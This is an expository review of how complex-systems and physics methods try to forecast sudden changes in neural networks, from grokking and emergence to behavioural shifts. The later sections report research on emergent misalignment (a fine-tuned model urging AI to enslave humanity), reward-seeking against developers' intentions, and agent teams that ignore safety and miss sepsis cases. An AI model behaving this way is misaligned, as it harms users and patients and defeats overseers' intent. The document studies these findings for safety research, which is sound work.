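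Krakauer and colleagues object to calling a jump in a test score "emergence" unless a shorter description of the network comes with it. They also reject double descent as evidence of emergence, because ordinary linear regression shows it too. Havlík (2025) disagrees in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that abilities arise from the joint action of many simple units, as in other complex systems. Part of the argument is that networks are extremely sensitive to small changes. In one experiment, changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected the trained network as much as replacing all the initial weights. But Havlík considers it practically impossible to predict when an ability will appear, so the argument yields no testable forecast.

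### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast a sudden jump in ability. Models too small to have an ability all score at chance, so extrapolating from their scores can't predict when it will appear. They found that *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the task, lowers the threshold a model must reach to show the ability, and that more examples lower it further. They could therefore measure the threshold for several amounts of fine-tuning and extrapolate to a model with almost none.

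They described performance as flat until the loss L on ordinary text falls to a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

To predict when an ordinary model would acquire the ability, they set D to the small number of examples in a prompt. They fitted the constants to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then compared the predicted threshold with the one observed in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were off by less than 0.1 in loss on all four tasks. When they left the most advanced versions out of the fit, the method still worked for models trained with more computation: 4.3 times as much for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for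 CommonsenseQA.

These results count as forecasts because the fit did not use the larger models. The evidence is limited because Snell and colleagues compared different formulas for E(D) on the same four tasks. An error of 0.1 in loss can also be large. They tried only once to forecast an ability that no model in the family yet had. They predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve the difficult programming problems in a test called APPS at a loss 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so the forecast remains untested.

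OpenAI had extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in computation for abilities that small models already show to some degree. Snell and colleagues made harder forecasts, which extended across about a fourfold increase. Their forecasts also came from curve fitting, not from a theory of phase transitions.

### Forecasting a jump within one training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a model would learn to copy from context during training. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary", a model can predict "Smith" by finding the earlier "Mary" and copying what followed. The attention heads that do this are called *induction heads*. They depend on other heads that look back one token, which researchers had already identified as a precursor.

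Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor passed a fixed threshold about 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted the order in which the models began copying almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977. The training loss predicted the order equally well but crossed its threshold only 50 steps before copying appeared, when the jump had already begun.

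Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training new models. The 300-step forecast interval contained the jump in ten out of ten runs with a wider network and in nine out of ten with a new artificial language. But the 975-step gap depended on the learning rate, and halving the rate more than doubled it. A new rule put the jump at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it was correct in all five runs at an untried learning rate. This interval is wide. For an alarm at step 5,400, it runs from about 6,000 to 7,350, which is most of the range over which the original 30 models differed. However, the new rule still works when a change of settings moves the whole range.

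The precursor can also give false alarms. Howe designed ten runs in which copying could not develop, using a language where looking back one token was useful in itself, and the precursor triggered a warning in all ten. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms. Larger public models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2) showed the same order of events, but too few saved versions exist to time the events precisely.

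These are the best-tested forecasts of a jump during training, and they depend on knowing which internal part must form before the ability can appear. That knowledge came from *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's parts carry out a computation. For most abilities, nobody knows of such a part.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more extreme delay. They trained small transformers on tasks such as modular addition, showing them only part of the table of answers. A network soon fitted all its training examples but did no better than chance on the rest. Long afterwards, its accuracy on the unseen examples rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They called this *grokking*. One common explanation is that the network first memorises the answers, then weight decay slowly favours a general rule, which needs smaller weights.

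Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel (2023) treated grokking as a *first-order* transition, in which the order parameter jumps and two states can coexist, as ice and water do at the freezing point. A first-order transition is a natural model for a delayed jump because a system can remain in its old state long after the new one has become more stable, as water sometimes stays liquid below its freezing point.

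"Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks" analyses networks learning either a cubic polynomial or modular addition, using a statistical-physics theory of how features adapt to data. Before the transition, the weights of the hidden units follow a single bell-shaped distribution. After it, some units have aligned with the rule to be learned and others have not, much like a mixture of ice and water. The delayed jump was already known, so explaining it was a retrodiction. The theory also gave the weight distributions, which measurements could have contradicted. But it describes networks that have trained long enough to reach equilibrium. It can give the conditions under which a network learns the general rule, such as the amount of data, but not the training step at which a particular network will jump.

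Other researchers link grokking to criticality. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, calls earlier explanations qualitative and describes grokking as self-organised criticality in which an effective dimension of the gradients changes. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses a similar quantity as an order parameter and aligns its measurements with the moment of grokking, which locates the transition after it has happened. Criticality is also hard to reconcile with the view of grokking as a first-order transition, because a standard first-order transition, like the freezing of water, does not involve criticality.

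### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory in which simple and complex solutions compete. It concerns *singular* models, in which different settings of the weights can produce the same function. Neural networks are singular because, for example, a unit's incoming weights don't affect the function when its outgoing weight is zero.

The theory measures how much room a solution has. Around a minimum of the loss, consider all the weights whose loss is within a small amount e of the lowest value. Apart from logarithmic factors, their volume shrinks as

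volume ∝ e^λ

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. For a single weight w with loss w², the permitted range is proportional to √e, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, and λ is 1/4. A model with d weights that all matter independently has λ = d/2, so λ is roughly half the number of weights that a solution uses.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how this leads to sudden changes. In Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible weights by how well they explain n examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

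n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a coefficient lower by 10. With n examples, the higher loss counts 0.01n against the simple solution, and the lower coefficient counts 10 ln n in its favor. The simple solution is preferred up to about 9,100 examples, where the two terms are equal, and the complex one is preferred beyond that. The two solutions compete like the two states in a first-order transition. Someone who knew both losses and both coefficients beforehand could forecast the switch.

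Researchers usually estimate λ by sampling weights near those that training has already found. Gradient descent does not follow the Bayesian formula, which counts examples rather than training steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theory and gradient descent but consider the theory a useful guide. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found some support for it in a toy network small enough for them to derive its loss exactly. Gradient descent moved between the solutions the theory had identified, from simple ones with high loss to complex ones with low loss.

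Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied the coefficient to transformers in 2024. They estimated it repeatedly while training a small language model and another transformer that learned linear regression, then divided training into stages at the points where the estimates levelled off. The stages matched changes in behaviour, some of which were hard to see in the loss. The language model first learned which tokens follow one another, then longer phrases, then induction. But Howe points out that the method detects stages only in retrospect, because nobody can tell that the estimates have levelled off until training has passed that point. The coefficient's value also does not show which ability comes next.

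In 2025 Liam Carroll and colleagues used the theory to explain why some transformers first learn a general method for regression and later replace it with one specialised to their training tasks. The general method is simpler but less accurate on those tasks, so the formula favours it only at first. Researchers had already observed the replacement, so this is also a retrodiction.

### Early-warning signs

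Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs of a jump that don't require a detailed theory of the system. The best known is *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer to return to its state after a disturbance as that state becomes less stable. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) lists two measurable consequences, rising variance and rising correlation between successive values.

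A short calculation shows the effect. Let a quantity lose a fraction k of its deviation from equilibrium at each step, and then receive a random push with variance v. The correlation between successive values is 1 − k, and the variance settles at

variance = v / [ 1 − (1 − k)² ]

When k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the variance from 1.3v to 5.3v. At k = 0.01, the variance is about 50v. Even in nature, these increases do not precede every jump. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems in which the stable region narrows before a jump, so variance and correlation fall.

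Slowing occurs in neural networks, but the evidence does not show it happening before a jump in ability. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) measured how long the share of proper nouns in generated text took to settle. This time began to increase at about the hundredth training step, which is also where the paper places the transition. In *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024), networks learning chorales took longer to train as their width approached the minimum needed to fit the data. An engineer could extend that trend to estimate the minimum width, but not to predict a jump in any one network, because the trend compares different networks.

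The solvable linear network suggests why the classic signs may be missing. The theory of slowing down assumes that a system stays near equilibrium while outside conditions slowly make that equilibrium unstable. In the linear network, the starting point is already unstable, and a weak pattern grows at a constant rate until it becomes visible. For the pattern of strength 1 in the table above, half the waiting time passes before its learned strength reaches 0.001, and by then its share of the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. Someone could forecast the jump by measuring the pattern itself and extrapolating its growth, but would see almost nothing in the loss, much as in Howe's experiment.

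Most proposed warning signs for grokking therefore measure something inside the network. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the overall size of the weights usually falls only at or after the transition, and that measures based on the weights' singular values tend to give little warning. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports about 12,000 steps of warning from a measure of entropy, and compares the pattern to critical slowing down. But its formula explained only 54% of the variation in the time left before grokking, and was fitted only to runs that grokked.

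*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. In 11 of 13 runs on a language task, this measure rose before the network generalised. The paper fits the warning time, the number of steps between this rise and grokking, as 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18. The formula breaks down for the slowest runs, because for a network that groks after 115,000 steps it gives a warning time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training started. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that the same measure also grew 30- to 50-fold in control runs that never generalised, which is a further problem for using it as a warning.

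An alarm needs testing on runs that do not jump, as well as on new ones that do. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) does this and reports both warning times and false alarms, but its test set had only five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. Howe applied the same standard to 466 grokking runs. An alarm based on the size of the weights worked under ordinary conditions, but gave no warning once an experimenter controlled that size. A measure based on the spectrum of the network's internal signals seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs and responded mainly to the experimenter's changes to training.

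## Abrupt changes in behaviour, in one model and in groups of models

A model can become dangerous without becoming more capable, for example by starting to give harmful advice. Like jumps in ability, some of these changes look sudden, and physicists have described several of them as phase transitions or tipping points. For groups of models, a theory of social conventions predicts when a few members that keep their behaviour fixed can change everyone else's.

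### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some that recommended AI enslave humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model broadly harmful. They discovered it by experiment, and no one had predicted it from a theory of phase transitions.

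Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the moment of change in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. To make the change easier to follow, they froze one model and trained only a tiny addition to a single layer:

new output = old output + (a · h) b

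Here h is the layer's input, and a and b are two vectors that training adjusts. Within a short stretch of training, b changed direction and the gradient peaked. When Turner and colleagues amplified the addition, the share of harmful answers also rose abruptly at around the same point in training.

Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch borrowed more from physics in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). Their order parameters were questions in plain English, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values, and another language model used them to score the answers. They also compared the model's answers before and after each training step, and placed the transition where they differed most. This let them calculate how much of the total change each order parameter captured. Alignment changed, but so did verbosity and other aspects of the answers. The behaviour changed most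 sharply after the gradient had peaked.

Both groups located the turning point after it had happened, and Arnold and Lörch's comparison requires answers from after the transition. Their work is more than a loose analogy, because they named their order parameters and the measurements could have shown a gradual change. But a forecast would have to predict the training step of the turning point from the dataset and training settings. The gradient peak comes before the turning point, so it might serve as a warning, but gradients can also peak for harmless reasons.

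### A formula for the moment output turns bad

A model's output can also turn from good to bad within a single response, while its weights stay fixed. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, the physicists Johnson and Huo (2025) derived a formula for how many good words come before the first bad one. They started from a single attention head, which they call the "atom" of a language model.

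In their simplified head, every token is a fixed vector. The head computes a weighted average c of all the vectors so far, in which a token x has a weight proportional to exp(x · last token). The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with c. Let P be the prompt, G a good token and B a bad one. After n good tokens,

c ∝ e^(P·G) P + n e^(G·G) G

The output stays good as long as c·G is larger than c·B. Setting the two equal gives the tipping point:

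n* = e^(P·G − G·G) × P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)

Suppose P·G = 3, P·B = 2.5, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.3. The response starts with good tokens because P·G is larger than P·B. But each good token pulls c towards G, and G has a larger dot product with B than with itself. The formula gives n* = 12.3, so the output turns bad after 13 good tokens. If P·G were 4 instead of 3, it would turn bad after about 100.

The output never tips in this way if G·B is smaller than G·G. Tipping therefore requires the bad token's vector to be longer than the good one's. Johnson and Huo also conclude that politeness makes no difference, because words like "please" have dot products near zero with both G and B.

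The derivation is exact for this head, but the head is much simpler than a real model. It operates without other heads or layers, has no information about word order, and uses identity matrices in place of the learned matrices that normally transform the tokens. The 2025 test compared the formula with a simulation of the same head, and both gave n* = 10. That checks the algebra but provides no evidence about real models. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, then showed that an attention head is mathematically equivalent to a system of interacting spins at a certain temperature. This ties the work to statistical physics, although the algebra above is enough to derive the formula.

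*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) was the first to test the formula on real models, using six with 124 to 410 million parameters. G and B now stood for classes of statements, such as "the Earth is round" for G and "the Earth is flat" for B. Johnson and Huo averaged each model's internal signals over six phrases of each kind to get the two vectors. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the output would tip immediately or after a delay.

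The method was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. A method with that lower success rate would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time, even if the cases were independent. The reported p-value of 0.0007 is lower because it compares the result with tossing a coin. The calculation also used the first token the model generated, so it did not predict immediate tipping entirely in advance. Both failures involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat".

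In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) admit the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head version and derive one for many layers. The new version correctly classified 19 of 21 cases with no fitted constants. Six of the seven models were the same as before, and the seventh had 12 billion parameters. All seven are older models without the safety training of a modern chatbot. Huo and Johnson caution that the two classes were unequal in size and that the cases were not independent.

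These results are forecasts, but only of whether tipping is immediate or delayed. The quantity that matters to a developer monitoring conversations is how far the current text lies along the line from the average good phrase to the average bad one. Interpretability researchers already use such lines as simple detectors, without a theory of spins. The theory would be more useful if it predicted the number of words before a tip more accurately than extrapolating from the detector's readings.

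### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Other traits of those attempts become more common too, even if they don't affect the score. Safety researchers worry especially about *reward-seeking*, in which a model tries to score highly instead of doing what its developers intended.

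*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

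The language of traits and selection comes from evolutionary theory, not from any of the four traditions. Krakauer counts evolution among the foundations of complexity science, so the field could claim some credit under a generous definition. A separate Cambridge paper makes the connection to biology explicit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

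change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of those 1.1 times as likely. The other answers must become 0.975 times as likely for the probabilities to add up to 1. Flattering answers rise to 22%, and the covariance is 0.02.

Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. They measured how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model. The equation closely matched the changes in this influence over 100 training steps. But ω contains the probabilities after the step, so the equation describes a change that has already happened. To forecast the change, one would have to calculate ω from the rewards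 before the step.

The prediction about variety needs a further argument. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over either 10 tasks or 1,000. A trick that works in only one task gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice when there are 10 tasks, but only 10 when there are 1,000. A strategy that carries over perfectly to every task gets 10,000 either way.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, turns this idea into a toy model. It resembles the *replicator equation*, the standard description of competing types in a population:

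dp/dt = p (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the share of attempts that show the trait. In the toy model, the two average rewards also change as the model gets better at each approach, and practice on one task partly carries over to others. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the tasks are varied enough. The required variety follows a power law in the initial rarity. This assumes that reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do.

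The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. For instance, it assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds, and that getting better at a task directly does not improve a reward-seeker's skill. A reader objected that arithmetic carries over between tasks but has nothing to do with reward. Variety should therefore favour general strategies of every kind, most of which are harmless.

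Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified their decomposition in several training pipelines and models. This supports their explanation of why traits spread, but the claim about variety needs a separate test comparing training runs that use equal computation and differ only in how varied the tasks are.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking at all is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they believe this earns more reward. But vigji (2026) repeated the experiment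 with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared stages of training, so neither tested the effect of variety.

### The naming game

Complexity researchers had a theory for groups of models well before the experiments. In the *naming game*, which grew out of work by Luc Steels in 1995, each agent keeps a list of possible names for an object. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker picks a name from its list and offers it to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds the name to its list. Each match removes competing names, so the group ends up with one name without anyone coordinating it.

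Suppose everyone uses the old name, and then a share p of the group switches to a new name and never changes again. Among the other agents, let a be the share with only the new name on their lists, b the share with only the old one, and m the share with both. Mean-field theory gives

da/dt = m² + am − ab + 1.5 pm

db/dt = m² + bm − ab − pb

The term pb describes committed agents introducing the new name to agents who had only the old one. The term bm describes agents with both names dropping the new one. When p is small, the two processes balance while most of the group still uses the old name. As p rises, the share of agents with only the old name falls to about 65%, and then the balance disappears. In 2011 Jierui Xie and colleagues calculated that this happens when p is about 10%. The time until the new name takes over grows exponentially with the size of the group below that threshold,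 but only logarithmically above it.

Variants of the theory give thresholds between 10% and 40%. Damon Centola and colleagues found about 25% in experiments with people in 2018.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli played the game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Baronchelli had helped develop the theory. Most groups were 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. At each step, two agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each prompt listed the agent's last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

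Every kind of model settled on a shared letter, and all but the oldest, Llama 2, did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. The naming game had predicted this outcome, and a simulation of it closely reproduced the rise in the rate of successful matches. This counts as a prediction by complex systems science even in the narrow sense, although it concerns groups of trained models and not the training of a network.

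The theory treats all names alike, so each letter should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others. This happened even when individual agents had no initial preference. Given the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent without any memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time. This happened because the model used its memory asymmetrically. After one sequence of two failures, it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents one at a time, before they have any memory, would not reveal this bias.

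Ashery and colleagues then started groups of 24 or 48 agents in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other. As the theory predicts, the whole group switched once there were enough committed agents, and below that number it settled into a mixture. But the threshold varied from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned its weaker letter without any committed agents.

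The prediction that a threshold exists was therefore correct, but its predicted size was of little use. Some of the variation may come from how the experiments were run. The Llama 3 agents, which produced the 2% figure, remembered three interactions instead of five. For the other models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, and near a threshold a group can take much longer to switch. To find out how many compromised agents could take over a group, a developer would have to measure the threshold for each model and each convention, and cannot assume that one agent is too few.

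### Teams that neglect safety

Experimenters have found other group effects without using a theory of this kind. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but gave less attention to safety and ethics.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and sending one home cost $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. They could not meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost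 an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

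Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, a concept from social psychology. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others could help. In the AI teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they noticed a danger, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job.

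Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one programmer the authority to change any part of the program to meet it. Teams with both changes caught about as many sepsis cases as single agents did.

Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao had already concluded in 2025, using a mathematical theory of diffused responsibility, that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent such diffusion. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that this theory does not predict their findings, because it concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, whereas they measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. They also measured the sepsis gap for a basic team of only one size, nine agents,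 so the results do not show whether the gap grows steadily with team size or appears abruptly at some size.

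## What safety researchers have asked of complex systems science

Teams of AI agents missed sepsis cases that single agents caught, so a group can be less safe than its members. Some safety researchers expect such surprises from any system with many interacting parts and want their field to learn from complex systems science. Others think calling something a "complex system" explains very little.

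### Networks as complex adaptive systems

A *complex adaptive system*, such as road traffic, has many parts that adjust to their surroundings and to one another. When a city builds a new road to relieve congestion, more people decide to drive, and the congestion can return. Researchers who consider deep networks complex adaptive systems argue that ordinary engineering will not make them safe. Engineers usually rely on dependable components, separate modules and backups. But training spreads a network's functions across many weights, so there may be no faulty module to replace. Networks also often learn the same function several times, so a harmful function could survive the removal of one copy.

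These researchers base their advice to developers on other adaptive systems. Weak doses of an antibiotic let some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. Similarly, a model that starts training under graders who are easy to fool could learn to deceive them, and then get better at it as the graders improve. The researchers therefore advise developers to use good graders from the start. They also recommend deploying several different models, so that one fault doesn't affect them all, avoiding feedback loops in which a system speeds up its own improvement, and not building some systems at all.

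Critics find the argument partly circular, because if "complex" means hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. They also object that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control, when a failed attempt can be followed by another. A city whose new road fills with traffic can try a toll next. And a unit in a network does not make decisions as a driver does. Advocates answer that groups of units might come to act like agents, and that the users and companies around a model certainly adapt to it.

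The experiments with groups of models support part of this case. Groups developed a preference for certain letters that tests of single agents missed, so checking each component is not enough. But clear responsibility for the safety of the whole program, the remedy that worked best for the sepsis teams, is ordinary engineering practice. The antibiotic argument needs a separate test that compares a model with good graders throughout to one whose graders improve until they are equally good.

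The Alignment of Complex Systems research group works on the mathematics of systems that contain both people and AIs. Filan (2024) interviews the group's leader in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*.

### Did systems theory foresee misaligned goals?

Some advocates also claim that complex systems thinking predicted problems that safety researchers later rediscovered. Their main example is *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a network that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. The advocates point to two much older maxims by the physician John Gall: "Systems develop goals of their own the instant they come into being" and "Intrasystem goals come first".

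The dates support them, though one needs correcting. They date *The Systems Bible* to 1975, but the book published that year was called *General Systemantics*. Gall first used the later title for the third edition (Gall, 2002), which added new axioms. Both maxims already appear in the 1978 paperback, about four decades before the term "mesa-optimisation" was introduced.

The wording is a bigger problem, because Gall's *Systemantics* is a satire on large organisations. It defines a "coefficient of fiction" as the share of reality that fails to reach the responsible administrator, and puts it above 0.99 in the executive suites of most large corporations. A review in the magazine Reason grouped the book with Murphy's law, Parkinson's law and the Peter principle. Gall's organisations acquire new goals because they contain people with careers and budgets to protect. Mesa-optimisation needs a different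 explanation. Training rewards a network's outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same outputs. Taken literally, the first maxim is also false for neural networks, because a newly initialised network has random weights and no goals.

The maxims are not forecasts, because they specify no measurable outcome and no conditions under which a system would not develop its own goals. They could still have prompted someone to look for the problem.

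Gall also argues that a large system does not do the same job as a small one. A supermarket chain supplies "fresh" apples that workers picked green and stored for weeks, unlike a local grocer's. Advocates read such maxims as a warning that a safe small model may become unsafe when developers scale it up. New abilities do appear in larger models, but the maxim is too general, since engineers can predict a large model's loss and best learning rate from small ones. Gall also claims that nobody can ordinarily use a complex system's structure to predict how it will fail. If that is true of neural networks, it limits what any theory can offer safety researchers.

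### Does the label mean anything?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that complex systems thinking helps. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a dialogue published by Ammann (2023), he calls it "usually a trap". He had spent a lot of time on work in the Santa Fe style and concluded several times that the writers were not really saying anything. He also argues that a field makes progress when its members share ways of settling disagreements, such as statistical tests and proofs, and that much interdisciplinary work lacks them.

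Ammann agrees that some of the work is hollow, but replies that the better research shares methods from physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems. The field is unusual in defining itself by these methods instead of by a subject such as biology. Ammann also thinks the field deals better with interactions between an agent and its environment. A researcher who holds the environment fixed may wrongly conclude that everything important happens inside the agent.

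One commenter on the dialogue complained that a textbook definition of a complex system was broad enough to cover anything. Another defended the field as the physicist's way of thinking applied to complicated things, but that definition makes it impossible to separate the field's contribution from that of physics. A third proposed testing several methods on the same problem in the same simulation and agreeing on what counts as a better answer. That would test the field's value more directly than a better definition could. Network scientists have done something similar on a small scale by comparing link prediction with random rewiring.

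Baker (2024), in *On Complexity Science*, admits that much of the field "sounds a lot like woo", and gives the edge of chaos as an example. Baker still sees one question connecting the field's many subjects: how would particles interact if they could think?

A stricter definition of a complex system does not help developers identify which networks are dangerous. The philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner require a complex system to have many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback and an inflow from outside, and to show at least one product of these, such as robustness. A network in training arguably qualifies, because it has many units, each weight changes according to the signals at its two ends, those changes affect later signals, and new data keep arriving. But a harmless image classifier meets the definition as well as a dangerous agent does.

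Universality has a similar limitation. Physicists value properties that appear in many systems whatever their details, because such properties have simple explanations. Safe behaviour is probably not such a property. If only a small fraction of possible networks are safe, a law that holds for nearly all networks cannot distinguish the safe ones from the rest.

### Studying models from the top down

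In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) draw on complex systems science to argue that safety researchers should not try to explain a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not follow individual molecules. They note that a large model's weights take up terabytes, and argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out the unusual cases where risks often arise. They prefer *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. As evidence, they cite models that keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and a test in which a leading interpretability method detected harmful requests worse than a simple baseline did.

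The argument about unusual cases also counts against their own proposal, because a summary of activity across many neurons leaves out details too. The best-tested forecast of a jump during training, Howe's prediction of when models learn to copy from context, relied on knowing which attention heads had to form first. The two approaches need not compete, since weather forecasts also depend on equations that physicists can derive from the behaviour of molecules. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of networks, and place it between the physics of training and the psychology of abilities and goals.

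### The safety case for theories of training

Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI, and that a technology is difficult to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly. Their theory would also test the assumptions behind interpretability. For example, researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in a network's internal signals. If that assumption is false, a detector that looks along such a direction could miss deception. Simon and colleagues add that even if AI understands itself before people do, people will still have to oversee AI systems unless they trust those systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can follow would help.

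Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a more specific case for singular learning theory. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, so they can behave differently in new situations. Passing the same tests therefore does not show that both are safe. Even if the training data fully specify the intended behaviour, learning may favour a simpler solution that departs from it.

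Their formula for competing solutions shows how this could happen. Suppose the unintended solution has a learning coefficient 10 lower than the intended one, but goes wrong so rarely that its average loss is only a billionth higher. Bayesian learning would favor the unintended solution up to about 260 billion examples. These numbers are hypothetical. The theory also assumes that the data do not depend on the model, but in reinforcement learning the model's actions determine what it learns from next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this as a further challenge.

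They also answer the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. Tinkerers built the first steam engines, but higher pressures led to fatal accidents and government investigations, and running the engines safely came to require thermodynamics. The comparison is a good argument for developing a theory, but it also suggests that the theory may come only after serious accidents.

### Four jobs for a theory

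Safety researchers could use a theory that did any of these jobs:

1. warn of a dangerous ability before a training run
2. show which training choices produce bad conduct
3. flag a harmful change while training is under way
4. set limits on a model's behaviour outside its tests

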